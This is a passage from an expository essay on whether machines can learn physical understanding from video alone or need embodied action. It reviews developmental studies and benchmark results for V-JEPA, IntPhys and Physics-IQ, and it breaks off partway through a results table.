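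The third view is therefore most plausible as a claim about reference and categories. Captioned pictures and narrated video can teach a network which things are cups, and on Mollo and Millière's account that may be enough for its representations to be about cups. Neither their argument nor Vong and colleagues' experiment implies that the network also learns what a cup is like to handle. Text can supply some of this, because people have written that wet china is slippery and that a full cup is heavier than an empty one. A robot picking up a wet cup needs more specific information, such as how hard to grip that cup, and it could lack this information even if it had a good concept of a cup.

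## The view that understanding the physical world requires acting in it

A robot that needs to know how hard to grip a wet cup could simply try. It could lift the cup, sense it starting to slide and tighten its gripper. Supporters of the fourth view think that physical understanding in general comes from experience of this kind, so a machine with nothing but recordings can't acquire it. Their argument runs as follows:

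1. Physical concepts such as "heavy", "fragile" and "slippery" concern what would happen if someone pushed a thing, lifted it or let it go.
2. A learner finds out what would happen by acting and sensing the result.
3. Recordings contain neither the learner's own acts nor the sensations that follow them.
4. Therefore, a learner that has only recordings can't understand the physical world.

The first premise fits ordinary usage, in which a fragile cup is one that would break if it fell, even if it never does. The third premise is true of ordinary footage.

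Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. If acting is the only way to find out what would happen, then the strong claim follows, that understanding requires a body. If a learner can also find out by watching, but needs far more examples, then only a weak claim follows, that acting is a much more efficient way to learn some things. Developers can collect more examples for a model that only watches, but this can make up for its lack of a body only if the strong claim is false.

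### From Piaget to robots

The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that infants build their knowledge of objects through their own actions, such as grasping things and searching for them. Rodney Brooks, then a roboticist at MIT, brought a related idea into AI. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued against having a robot reason from a detailed internal model of its surroundings. He built robots from simple layers of control that linked sensors to motors, so a robot could sense a chair and steer around it without storing a map. His work only partly supports researchers who want robots to act so that they will learn better world models, since he doubted that robots needed such models.

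*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk et al., 2020) applies the view to language. It describes progressively broader sources of experience for a machine: small text collections, web text, perception, physical action and social life. One of its examples is the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system trained on text may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that has also seen pictures and video can begin to learn how soft each object is, but it may misjudge the force involved because people in widely shared footage treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges. A robot that handled all three could discover that an orange resembles a baseball in weight and texture but has a peel like a banana.

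Other supporters come closer to the strong claim. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) describes motor experience as "our way to get access to the world" and holds that humans can perceive only by being a body. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) reports on a Santa Fe Institute workshop where Lisa Miracchi gave a talk called "Why Intelligent Reasoning Must Be Embodied". But even if humans can access the world only through their bodies, a machine might have another way, so extending the claim to machines requires separate evidence.

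The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, by Ellen Su, Solim LeGris, Todd Gureckis and Mengye Ren of New York University, makes the more cautious suggestion that children may learn physics by relating their own movements to changes in what they see. The team trained a V-JEPA model on video from children's head cameras, and it performed at chance on a test of physical expectations. They did not train a model on action data, so their work doesn't test whether such data would help. One of the datasets they recommend, BabyView, combines head-camera video with measurements of the camera's motion. This is still recorded data, so their proposal doesn't require the model to have a body.

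### The carried kittens

In a classic 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for a few hours a day. One kitten could walk, and a mechanism transferred its movements to a small basket that carried the other. The two kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

Held and Hein then tested how the kittens responded to what they saw. When someone lowers a normal kitten towards a table, it stretches out its paws before it touches the surface. It also avoids walking onto glass above an apparent drop, and blinks when an object comes towards its face. The kittens that had walked did all of this, while the carried kittens did not. But after two days of moving freely in a lit room, the carried kittens behaved normally too.

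Of the studies that supporters cite, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of acting, because it held the visual input nearly constant. It is strong evidence that watching alone was not enough for these animals to learn to guide their movements by sight. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because a kitten could pass each test only by moving in the right way. The tests can't show whether a carried kitten failed to see that the floor dropped away, or saw it but didn't know how to place its feet in response.

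Piaget observed that young babies don't search for a toy that someone has just covered, and concluded that they don't yet know it still exists. Later researchers instead measured how long babies look at an event, because babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used this method to find signs of object permanence in five-month-olds, who can't yet crawl and rarely search for hidden objects. The babies apparently expected a hidden object to still exist but couldn't show this by searching for it. In Held and Hein's tests, the carried kittens had no comparable way to show what they expected.

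This offers little reassurance to people building robots, which have to move as well as predict. A robot that has learned only from other people's footage is rather like the carried kitten, because it hasn't learned how its own commands change what its camera records. The kittens' quick recovery suggests that some of this learning may not take long once movement is possible, though a robot may not learn as quickly because it doesn't have a kitten's brain.

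### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

The Mandarin result that Bender and Koller cite against passive learning comes from an experiment on speech in *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003). Babies gradually lose the ability to distinguish sounds that their own language doesn't use. In the experiment, American nine-month-olds attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. In each session, a native speaker of Mandarin read from children's books and played with toys while the babies sat about a metre away. A comparison group had the same sessions in English.

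The babies then heard one syllable repeating, and an assistant trained them to turn their heads when it changed to another. The two syllables began with Mandarin consonants that differ only in how quickly the sound reaches its loudest point. Babies who had heard Mandarin were right 65.7% of the time, and those who had heard English were right 56.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Five hours of exposure had brought the Mandarin group to about the level of babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

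In a second experiment, other babies received the Mandarin sessions from high-quality recordings by the same speakers, either with pictures or as sound only.

| Group | Babies who finished | Average number of Mandarin syllables heard | Attention (1 to 5) | Better than the English group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, live speaker | 10 | 33,120 | 3.53 | Yes |
| Mandarin, video | 15 | 49,866 | 2.79 | No |
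| Mandarin, sound only | 13 | 49,866 | 1.48 | No |

The babies who had recordings heard about 50% more Mandarin but learned nothing that the test could detect. The live group also mostly sat, watched and listened, so they didn't learn by acting on physical objects. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person attracts attention and motivates learning, and that babies follow the speaker's gaze to the thing she is naming. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learning depends on social contact than that it depends on having a body.

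Lower attention may explain some of the difference, though probably not all of it, because the babies paid more attention to the video than to the sound alone but learned no more from it.

A later study suggests that the recordings did contain the necessary information. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes research by Kuhl and others in which babies learned Mandarin sounds better from video when another baby was with them. The researchers think company helps babies learn by making them more alert. The other baby didn't speak Mandarin, so whatever the pairs learned about its sounds must have come from the video.

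Babies can also learn some things from recordings without such help, so the Mandarin result is not a general rule. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites a study in which babies of eight to ten months recovered their sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. It also cites one in which one-year-olds recovered their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms by hearing a CD at home while their parents went about their routines.

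It is even less clear that the result applies to machines. A bored baby looks away from the television, but a network processes every clip it is given in training. The network could need more examples than a baby with a partner, because it has nobody whose gaze shows what matters. But the Mandarin experiment can't show how many more, because a network doesn't learn from a social partner the way a baby does.

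### The video deficit

Many other experiments have found that young children learn less from a screen than from a person in the room, a difference that psychologists call the video deficit. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 comparisons from 59 reports on children up to age six, with 3,004 participants in total according to langcog's *Video deficit* dataset page. On average, children who learned from video scored about half a standard deviation lower than those taught in person. According to Sparks (2020), in *How Can Video Lessons Affect Learning for the Youngest Students?*, if the typical child in the video group were at the 50th percentile, the typical child taught in person would be at the 69th.

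Sparks reports that the deficit fell by about half after the age of three, to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. That would put the typical child taught in person at about the 60th percentile of children taught by video. The true figures may be lower, because Strouse and Samson found signs that weak studies and the selective publication of positive results had exaggerated the effect.

According to the review *Effects of screen exposure on young children’s cognitive development*, six-month-olds copy an action as often after seeing it on a screen as after seeing it live, but by twelve months, babies need twice as many demonstrations on a screen as live. If the video simply left out something essential, the six-month-olds should have had trouble too. The older babies may be more sensitive to differences between a flat picture and a real scene, such as the lack of depth from two-eyed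 vision, or may find it harder to see how the picture applies to the toy in front of them.

The deficit was largest when children had to find a hidden object, which requires them to apply a picture to a real room. Chimpanzees have a similar difficulty. In *Chimpanzees utilize video as reference in a spatiotemporally distant search*, they could find food after watching a video of its location, but they did better after seeing the location directly.

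Help from a parent doesn't remove the gap completely. In *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support*, two-year-olds who watched demonstrations on a tablet with a parent's support scored about three quarters of a standard deviation lower than 93 children who had seen them live, even though the tablet group saw each demonstration three times and the live group saw it twice.

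These studies have a serious weakness as evidence for the embodiment view, though. In a typical imitation study, a child watches an adult do something with a toy, either in person or on a screen, and then gets a chance to copy it. Both groups learn by watching, so the comparison measures how much less children learn from a screen than in person, and provides little evidence about how much less they learn without acting. Bisk and colleagues cite children's trouble transferring knowledge from books and tablets to the physical world in support of embodied learning, but the change of medium could equally explain this trouble.

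The change of medium also affects some machines more than others. Unlike a network that trains on video and only answers questions about video, a robot trained on video has to apply what it learned to a real room, so it may face something like the toddler's problem as well as the carried kitten's.

Children do learn from screens. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development* reviews studies of children aged three to eleven, many of which found that children knew more of the target words after watching videos that contained them. Gabrielle Strouse told Education Week that people sometimes misread research on the deficit as showing that young children can't learn from video. In her view, "they don't learn as efficiently" and may need more repetition. This is close to the weak claim, although her evidence is about learning from screens rather than learning without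 acting.

### People born without arms

If understanding an action required having performed it, people born without arms should have trouble recognising what other people do with theirs. Some psychologists expected this because watching someone wave activates parts of the brain that would control the same movement, and they thought the viewer recognises the wave by silently imitating it.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compared eight people born without normally formed arms to 27 people with typical bodies. An actress mimed 20 familiar actions, such as playing the guitar, with no objects in view. Participants saw each clip in 14 versions, lasting from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds, and guessed the action after each one. The eight needed a median of 4.3 versions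 to recognise an action, and the comparison group needed 4.7. The eight were therefore at least as good at recognising the movements, though most of them had never been able to make them.

A harder test, in which participants saw an actor only as twelve moving dots marking the main joints, gave a different result. For actions that depended on the arms, people born without arms named a median of 10 out of 20 correctly, against 14 in the comparison group. For actions that depended on the legs, the medians were 18 and 17, counting only the seven people born without arms who had legs. The eighth, born without arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when they saw them in ordinary video.

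Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) had concluded in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, an earlier study of five of the same people, that people can interpret actions efficiently without silently imitating them, even when the actions are shown only as dots. With three more participants, they partly revised this view and found that experience of making a movement probably does help when the picture is poor. They compare it to lip-reading, which helps people follow speech in a noisy room but isn't needed in a quiet one.

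Other studies of people with unusual bodies also have mixed results. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, some people with faces paralysed from birth recognised expressions efficiently, showing that this can be done without copying them. But *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020) found that people born with one hand made more errors than others when judging whether a pictured hand was left or right. People who had lost a hand later in life did not show this pattern, so early experience of having two hands seems to matter for this task.

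These results count against the idea that a viewer must have made a movement to recognise it. They don't refute the strong claim, because everyone in the studies had pushed, lifted and dropped things, often with their feet or mouth. One of the eight participants had working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders. In addition, the main task was to name an action, and a person or machine can correctly name a guitar player's movements without knowing how hard to press the strings.

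### How much acting saves

The studies favour the weak claim. Only the kitten experiment isolates the effect of acting, and its clearest result is a failure to guide movement. The Mandarin and video studies found obstacles to learning from recordings, but age, repetition or company reduced many of them. The strong claim could still be true of machines, but these experiments can't show that a learner without a body could never understand physical objects, because every kitten and child had a body.

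There is a clear reason why acting could be cheaper, and a simple example shows how large the saving can be. Suppose a learner wants to know how far a lopsided cup can hang over the edge of a table before it falls. The base is 8 centimetres wide, so the tipping point could be anywhere in that range. A robot that can place the cup wherever it likes tries the middle first. If the cup stays up, the tipping point must be further out, and if it falls, the point must be further in. Each trial halves the remaining range, so after $n$ trials the range is

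$$\frac{8}{2^n}\ \text{cm}$$

Eight trials narrow it to about 0.03 centimetres. A learner that watches other people put the same cup down at random positions has to wait until two of those positions happen to fall close to the tipping point, one on each side. After $n$ observations, the gap between the nearest two is on average about

$$\frac{2 \times 8}{n+1}\ \text{cm}$$

so it takes roughly 500 observations to reach the same precision. In real footage it would take more, because people usually put cups down well away from the edge.

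The saving comes from choosing informative trials, regardless of whose body carries them out. If one robot runs the eight trials and records where it put the cup and what happened, a model that reads the record learns the tipping point just as precisely. This is partly true of touch as well. Zhou and colleagues' network estimated hand forces from video much better after training on recordings from pressure gloves, even though the hands were not its own. Such cases are hard to reconcile with the strong claim, unless its supporters take "understanding" to mean more than knowing what would happen.

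Some knowledge transfers less well between bodies. The right command for closing a gripper around a wet cup depends on that gripper's motors and rubber pads, so a record made with a human hand or a different robot can only give the new robot an approximate command. The robot will probably have to learn the rest by trying, as the carried kittens had to walk before they could place their paws.

Needing fewer examples doesn't necessarily save developers money. Someone has to build the robot, supervise it and replace the cups it breaks, while the 500 clips may already be online. Bisk and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers couldn't get robots off the shelf as they could computer vision models. Acting is therefore most clearly worth the expense where recordings contain no useful examples, as with the grip of a newly built hand.

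## Whether models that only watch notice impossible events

Ordinary footage rarely shows how hard to grip a wet cup, but it often shows that cups are solid and continue to exist when hidden. A model that only watches therefore has many chances to learn these regularities. Researchers can test whether it has learned them by showing it videos in which an object passes through another or ceases to exist while hidden.

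The four views lead to different predictions. If predicting pixels teaches a model how the world works, a large pixel predictor should predict a vanishing cup less accurately than one that stays put. Supporters of feature prediction expect their own models to pass this test and pixel predictors to do worse. The view that recordings and words can ground concepts is mainly about what words refer to, so it predicts less here. But a vision-language model with a good concept of "solid" should identify which of two videos shows a ball passing through a wall. If the strong embodiment claim is right, every model that only watches should fail, whereas the weak claim allows success after enough footage.

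### Measuring surprise

Researchers adapted the test from a method psychologists call violation of expectation, which measures how long babies look at unexpected events. The baby sees two scenes that are alike except that something impossible happens in one of them. A baby might look longer at one scene because it prefers the picture, so experimenters usually show familiarisation scenes first to reduce this problem.

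A network doesn't look longer at anything, so researchers use its prediction error instead. Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA the first few frames of a short window of video and had it predict the features of the remaining frames. They then compared the prediction with the features of the frames that really followed. For a window that starts at frame $t$, with $C$ frames of context and $M$ frames to predict, the surprise is

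$$S_t = \lVert p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $p$ is the predictor, and $g$ is the slow copy of the encoder, from which only the features of the later frames count. V-JEPA's training reduces the same kind of error, but the weights don't change during the test. The window moves along the video two frames at a time, and the software averages the results.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the screen then comes down. In one video the ball is still there, and in the other it has gone. These numbers are invented:

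| Part of the video | Surprise, ball still there | Surprise, ball gone |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls towards the screen | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ball is behind the screen | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Screen comes down | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Nothing more happens | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The impossible video has the higher average, so the model gets this pair right. Guessing would be right half the time.

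Judging a single video is harder, because an ordinary video of a busy street might have an average surprise of 0.58. The real differences are also much smaller than the invented ones. When an object vanished or appeared from nowhere in Garrido and colleagues' tests, V-JEPA's average surprise rose by about 0.008, from about 0.56. The standard deviation among the possible videos was about twice that increase, at 0.016.

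A model could also get pairs right for the wrong reason, for instance because a ball that changes direction is always harder to predict than one that rolls straight. The best tests guard against this by using sets of four videos. In the first pair, a brick blocks the ball's path, so the ball should change course, and rolling straight through is impossible. The second pair has no brick, so rolling straight is normal and changing course is impossible. A model whose error is always higher when the ball changes course gets only the second pair right and scores 50%.

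### V-JEPA's results on three tests

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three existing collections of videos. IntPhys has about 360 videos of simple computer-generated scenes. GRASP has about 4,000 computer-generated videos covering ten physical properties, and InfLevel has about 4,000 videos of real objects. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

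The pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 and the vision-language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than untrained networks. The vision-language models don't produce a prediction error, so the team asked them which video was impossible. In 10% to 15% of cases, Gemini did not pick either video, for example answering that both were plausible, and the team counted these answers as wrong.

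Performance differs greatly between properties, which the averages don't show. To measure these differences, the team trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on HowTo100M's instructional videos and compared it with twenty untrained networks. The trained models did significantly better on the following properties.

| Property | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
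| Objects don't jump from place to place | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects don't jump from place to place | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Objects don't change their motion for no reason | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
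| Objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The two InfLevel failures are weak evidence about its grasp of physics, because those videos depend on an earlier clip that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA's window is too short to include it. The GRASP failures are stronger evidence. A model that does not register one object passing through another as more surprising lacks one of the most basic expectations about matter. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA's low frame rate may blur collisions, or that objects seldom collide in its training footage.

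Each score uses the number of context frames that worked best for that model and property. This helped every model, so it doesn't explain V-JEPA's lead, but it means the scores show each model's best performance. With a single fixed context length, V-JEPA's scores dropped but stayed above chance.

V-JEPA did well on IntPhys even when trained on only 128 hours of instructional video, getting more than 70% of pairs right for every property. That much footage was enough because training repeated it about 2,000 times, so the network processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. Variety mattered too, since a version trained only on Something-Something v2, which consists of short clips of hands moving objects, scored close to chance.

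### A harder test

Four months later, several of the same researchers published *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a test on which V-JEPA did little better than guessing. It has 1,416 videos made with a video-game engine, again in sets of four. The researchers kept the answers to 344 private so that developers couldn't train on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models they tested.

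| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, private set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos, 4 billion weights | Compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People (majority of three) | | | 96.4 | 92.4 |

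The models' scores on the main set are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so they somewhat overstate how well the models perform. On the private set, random guessing on 172 pairs would match V-JEPA 2's score about one time in twenty. People also had the harder task, because they judged each video separately, while the predictive models compared matched pairs and were still near chance.

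The new test's scenes are more realistic and varied than the old one's, with moving shadows and textured objects. The camera also moves in some scenes, so an object can disappear because the camera turned away from it. Every scene depends on something being out of sight, often for longer than in earlier tests.

Bordes and colleagues think memory is an important factor in the low scores. The videos last about ten seconds, but V-JEPA normally processes three or four seconds at a time. If a ball stays hidden for longer than that, the frames showing it go behind the screen are no longer in the model's input when the screen comes down. Spacing the frames further apart covers more time but makes the motion jerky. The moving camera can't be the main cause of the low scores, because models were also near chance when the camera was fixed. Cluttered backgrounds can't be either, because the predictive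 models scored between 46% and 54% on the easiest scenes, which show simple coloured shapes.

Some of the failure may therefore come from a short memory rather than from not expecting hidden objects to still exist. But people use object permanence mostly for things that have been out of sight for a while, so a model that loses track of a cup after four seconds has at best a small part of the understanding infants have.

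The IntPhys column also weakens the case for predicting abstract features rather than pixels. The only pixel predictor Garrido and colleagues tested was VideoMAEv2, which did badly. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos as a pixel predictor because it has to preserve enough detail to produce the picture, and it scored 85%, almost as high as V-JEPA 2. Cosmos is a much larger model, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but predicting abstract features is evidently not the only way to do well on simple scenes.

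### A child's-eye view

Infants learn without instructional videos to expect hidden objects to persist, so the models may have been trained on the wrong kind of footage. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tested this idea with SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The team trained a V-JEPA model on this footage and compared it with three others on IntPhys 2.

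| Model | Training footage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA (Garrido and colleagues' version) | 128 hours of instructional video | 0.54 |

The comparison was well designed in principle, because the last model had a similar amount of footage of a different kind, while the VideoMAE model had the same footage but learned from pixels. But all four scores are too close to chance to show which footage is better. The model trained on 128 hours scored 0.54, though it had scored above 70% on every property in the original IntPhys, so the new test is harder. Bordes and colleagues reported 57.5% for the same version of V-JEPA 2, and the gap between the two reports is larger than the spread among these four models.

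The child's-eye model also had much less training. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) found from the model's stored training record that it had processed about 467,000 clips, or roughly 260 hours, which is less than one pass through SAYCam. Garrido and colleagues' models each processed about 276 million clips.

However long the model trains on it, 472 hours of video is a small sample. A child awake twelve hours a day sees that much in less than six weeks. The model also had only the pictures, without sound, touch or any record of the child's movements. The experiment therefore shows that a modest amount of silent footage from cameras worn on children's heads isn't enough for this architecture and this test.

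Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA model for longer on the larger BabyView collection, which has about 868 hours of video, and used simpler tests than IntPhys 2. As training continued, the model's error became more concentrated on the objects that did something impossible, but its accuracy improved only modestly.

### What the error responds to

A model's error can be higher on the impossible video for reasons other than the impossible event. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible in 150 pairs of videos, and compared the error there with the average over the whole picture. For an early version of their BabyView model, the two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of these, the model's average error was higher on the impossible video, as it should be, but its error at the violation was lower. On pairs about continuous motion, the model trained on SAYCam was right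 about 80% of the time when they used the whole-picture average, but only 54% when they used the error at the violation.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 with a simulated ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling, so it is impossible for it to stop over the gap or fall through the platform. Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it.

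The team also classified a video as impossible if the model's error exceeded a set threshold. This was correct for 80.7% of videos with a gap but only 27.1% of those with a platform, and it wrongly flagged every ball that landed normally. In this experiment, V-JEPA 2's error depended mainly on how the ball moved. A ball that stops suddenly is apparently harder to predict than one that keeps going.

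This doesn't undermine the 98% on IntPhys, because that test uses matched sets of four videos. A model whose error always rose when a ball stopped would have scored 50%, so V-JEPA's error must have depended on the earlier part of the video as well as on how it ended. The GRASP results are less reliable. Garrido and colleagues noticed that untrained networks scored well above 50% on some properties because of irrelevant differences between the test's videos.

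### Newer models and trained probes

Several 2026 studies using IntPhys 2 train a probe on labelled examples to tell possible from impossible videos using a model's representations, rather than measuring the model's own prediction error. The probe can detect information that the prediction error doesn't reflect.

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, counted a set of four videos as correct only if both possible videos scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. The best result was 73.9%, from VideoMAE, an older model related to the pixel predictor that did badly in Garrido and colleagues' tests. V-JEPA 2 reached 66.0%, though its score varied by about twelve points between training runs, and the video generator LTX-Video reached about 50%.

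Other probes give a different ranking. Hristov and colleagues used a simpler probe, judged each video separately, and got 57.9% for V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% for VideoMAEv2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal states of video generators were more informative than those of V-JEPA 2 on the older tests. The best generator averaged 81% on IntPhys and InfLevel, against 71% for one version of V-JEPA 2.

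These scores aren't directly comparable with each other or with the surprise scores, but they all indicate that the models' representations contain some information about what is possible. The results conflict on whether learning from pixels or from features provides more of it.

Vision-language models have improved a lot since Gemini 1.5 Pro, but mostly on simple scenes. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind*, tested GPT-5.5 on predictions about simulated blocks and balls. It answered 86% of questions fully correctly, against 25% for guessing. They also used Physion++, where a model must work out an object's weight, friction or bounciness from how it moves and then predict whether two objects will touch. GPT-5.5 scored 58% and Gemini 3 Flash 52%, against 49% for guessing. Neither test requires models to judge whether an event is impossible, so the results are only indirect evidence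 of how these models would do on IntPhys 2.

Recent models can be badly wrong when researchers ask them to find violations of physics. In *PhyGround* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full marks for gravity to a generated video of a frisbee whose fall people rated as completely unrealistic. It gave the lowest mark to a collision between two steel balls that people found convincing. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model is wrong. *Principia* (2026) used videos of violations such as a long pendulum swinging faster than a short one, and reports that larger models were no better at identifying them.

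### How far the first result reaches

V-JEPA's 98% is valid for simple scenes. The test was well controlled, and V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos also did well on it. But Garrido and colleagues overstated the result when they wrote that V-JEPA "accurately and consistently distinguishes" videos that obey the laws of physics from those that don't. Their own scores of 66% and 62% showed that it did so only for some properties in some settings, and IntPhys 2 showed how narrow those settings were.

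Even the narrow result is a problem for the strong embodiment claim. V-JEPA has never moved anything, yet in simple scenes its predictions depend on objects that are out of sight. Defenders of the strong claim have to argue that this isn't understanding, or that understanding begins with harder cases. Solidity and collision might be such cases, because they involve contact between objects. Garrido and colleagues raise the possibility that a model has to interact with objects to learn how they affect one another, but they also point out that such contacts are uncommon in the training footage. Training a model on footage with many more contacts would be a direct way to tell the two explanations apart.

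## Whether video models predict what will happen next

In a surprise test, researchers show a model an event and measure how far the event differs from what the model predicted. A video generator has a harder task because it has to produce the event itself. Given a picture of a cup sticking out over the edge of a table, it has to show the cup staying or falling, and researchers can compare the video with what a real cup would do.

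If predicting enough video teaches a model how the world works, video generators should usually predict correctly what happens next, even in scenes unlike their training clips. Generators that only imitate typical footage should do well on familiar scenes and poorly on others.

### Balls outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained their own video generators on simulated videos of coloured balls so that they could control exactly what the training data contained. The balls moved at a constant speed, collided, or fell along a curve. The models had 22.5 million to 310 million weights, and the largest training sets had three million videos.

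In each test, a model received three frames, enough to work out how fast a ball was moving, and generated the rest. Software then measured the balls' velocities in the generated video and calculated the error

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T}\left|v_t^i - \hat v_t^i\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $v_t^i$ is the velocity of ball $i$ in the generated video at time $t$, and $\hat v_t^i$ is its true velocity.

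For balls moving at constant speed, with sizes and speeds inside the training range, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for the 310-million-weight model and the largest dataset. The software's own measurement error was 0.010, which left almost no room for improvement. For balls outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A mid-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

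The law in this test is very simple, since the ball keeps moving as before. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the closest training example instead of applying a rule. For example, a model trained on fast balls moving in both directions might make a slow ball reverse direction after the first few frames. A model trained on red balls and blue squares might turn a red square into a ball, apparently because colour counted for more than shape when the model matched a new scene to old ones.

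The models did better when a new scene combined familiar objects. Kang and colleagues made scenes from four of eight types of object, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. People who checked the generated test videos judged 67% physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on sixty. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, but it gives some support to the argument that varied footage leads to better predictions.

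These were small models trained only on simple shapes. A large commercial generator has probably been trained on footage of balls moving at almost every ordinary speed, which leaves far fewer everyday scenes unlike its training data. The study shows that a model can predict familiar motion almost perfectly without learning the rule behind it.

### Generated videos beside real ones

Motamed, Culp and colleagues tested large video generators against real footage in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The team filmed each event twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives a frame from the three-second mark, or several earlier frames if it can use them, usually with a description of the scene. It then generates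 the next five seconds.

The score combines four measurements: where things move, where and when they move, where and how much they move, and how far the pixels differ from the real video. The first is

$$\frac{|M_{real} \cap M_{gen}|}{|M_{real} \cup M_{gen}|}$$

where $M_{real}$ and $M_{gen}$ are the areas of the picture in which something moved in the real and generated videos. If each area covers 100 squares of a grid and they share 50, the result is 50 divided by 150, or 0.33. Two real takes of the same event reach only 0.678 on average, because dominoes never fall in exactly the same way twice. The team therefore scaled the overall score so that a second real take would get 100.

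"Do generative video models understand physical principles?" tested eight versions of six models: VideoPoet, Lumiere, Runway Gen 3, Pika 1.0, Stable Video Diffusion and OpenAI's original Sora. The best, a version of VideoPoet that receives several frames, scored 29.5 out of 100. Sora came last with 10.0. In a separate study, people compared real videos with generated ones and judged the generated video more physically plausible in only 3 of 200 comparisons.

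To measure realism, the team showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked which was generated. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, which is close to guessing, and between 75% and 87% of the time for the other models. Sora was therefore the most realistic model by this measure, although it was the worst at physics.

Motamed and colleagues show that a video can look real and still be physically wrong. They also describe physical understanding as "unrelated to visual realism", but eight model versions are too few to establish this. The correlation between the two was −0.46, and one that strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Without Sora, the published scores give a weak positive correlation of about 0.2, and Sora lost points for cutting to new shots when the instructions called for a fixed camera.

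### Newer scores and a revised test

By June 2026, the highest score on Physics-IQ had risen to 62.6, according to *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026). The score came from a system that uses a feature-predicting model to guide a video generator. Rädsch and colleagues also audited the benchmark and found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the event. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement from the scoring and gave every video equal weight, then tested six newer generators.

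| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
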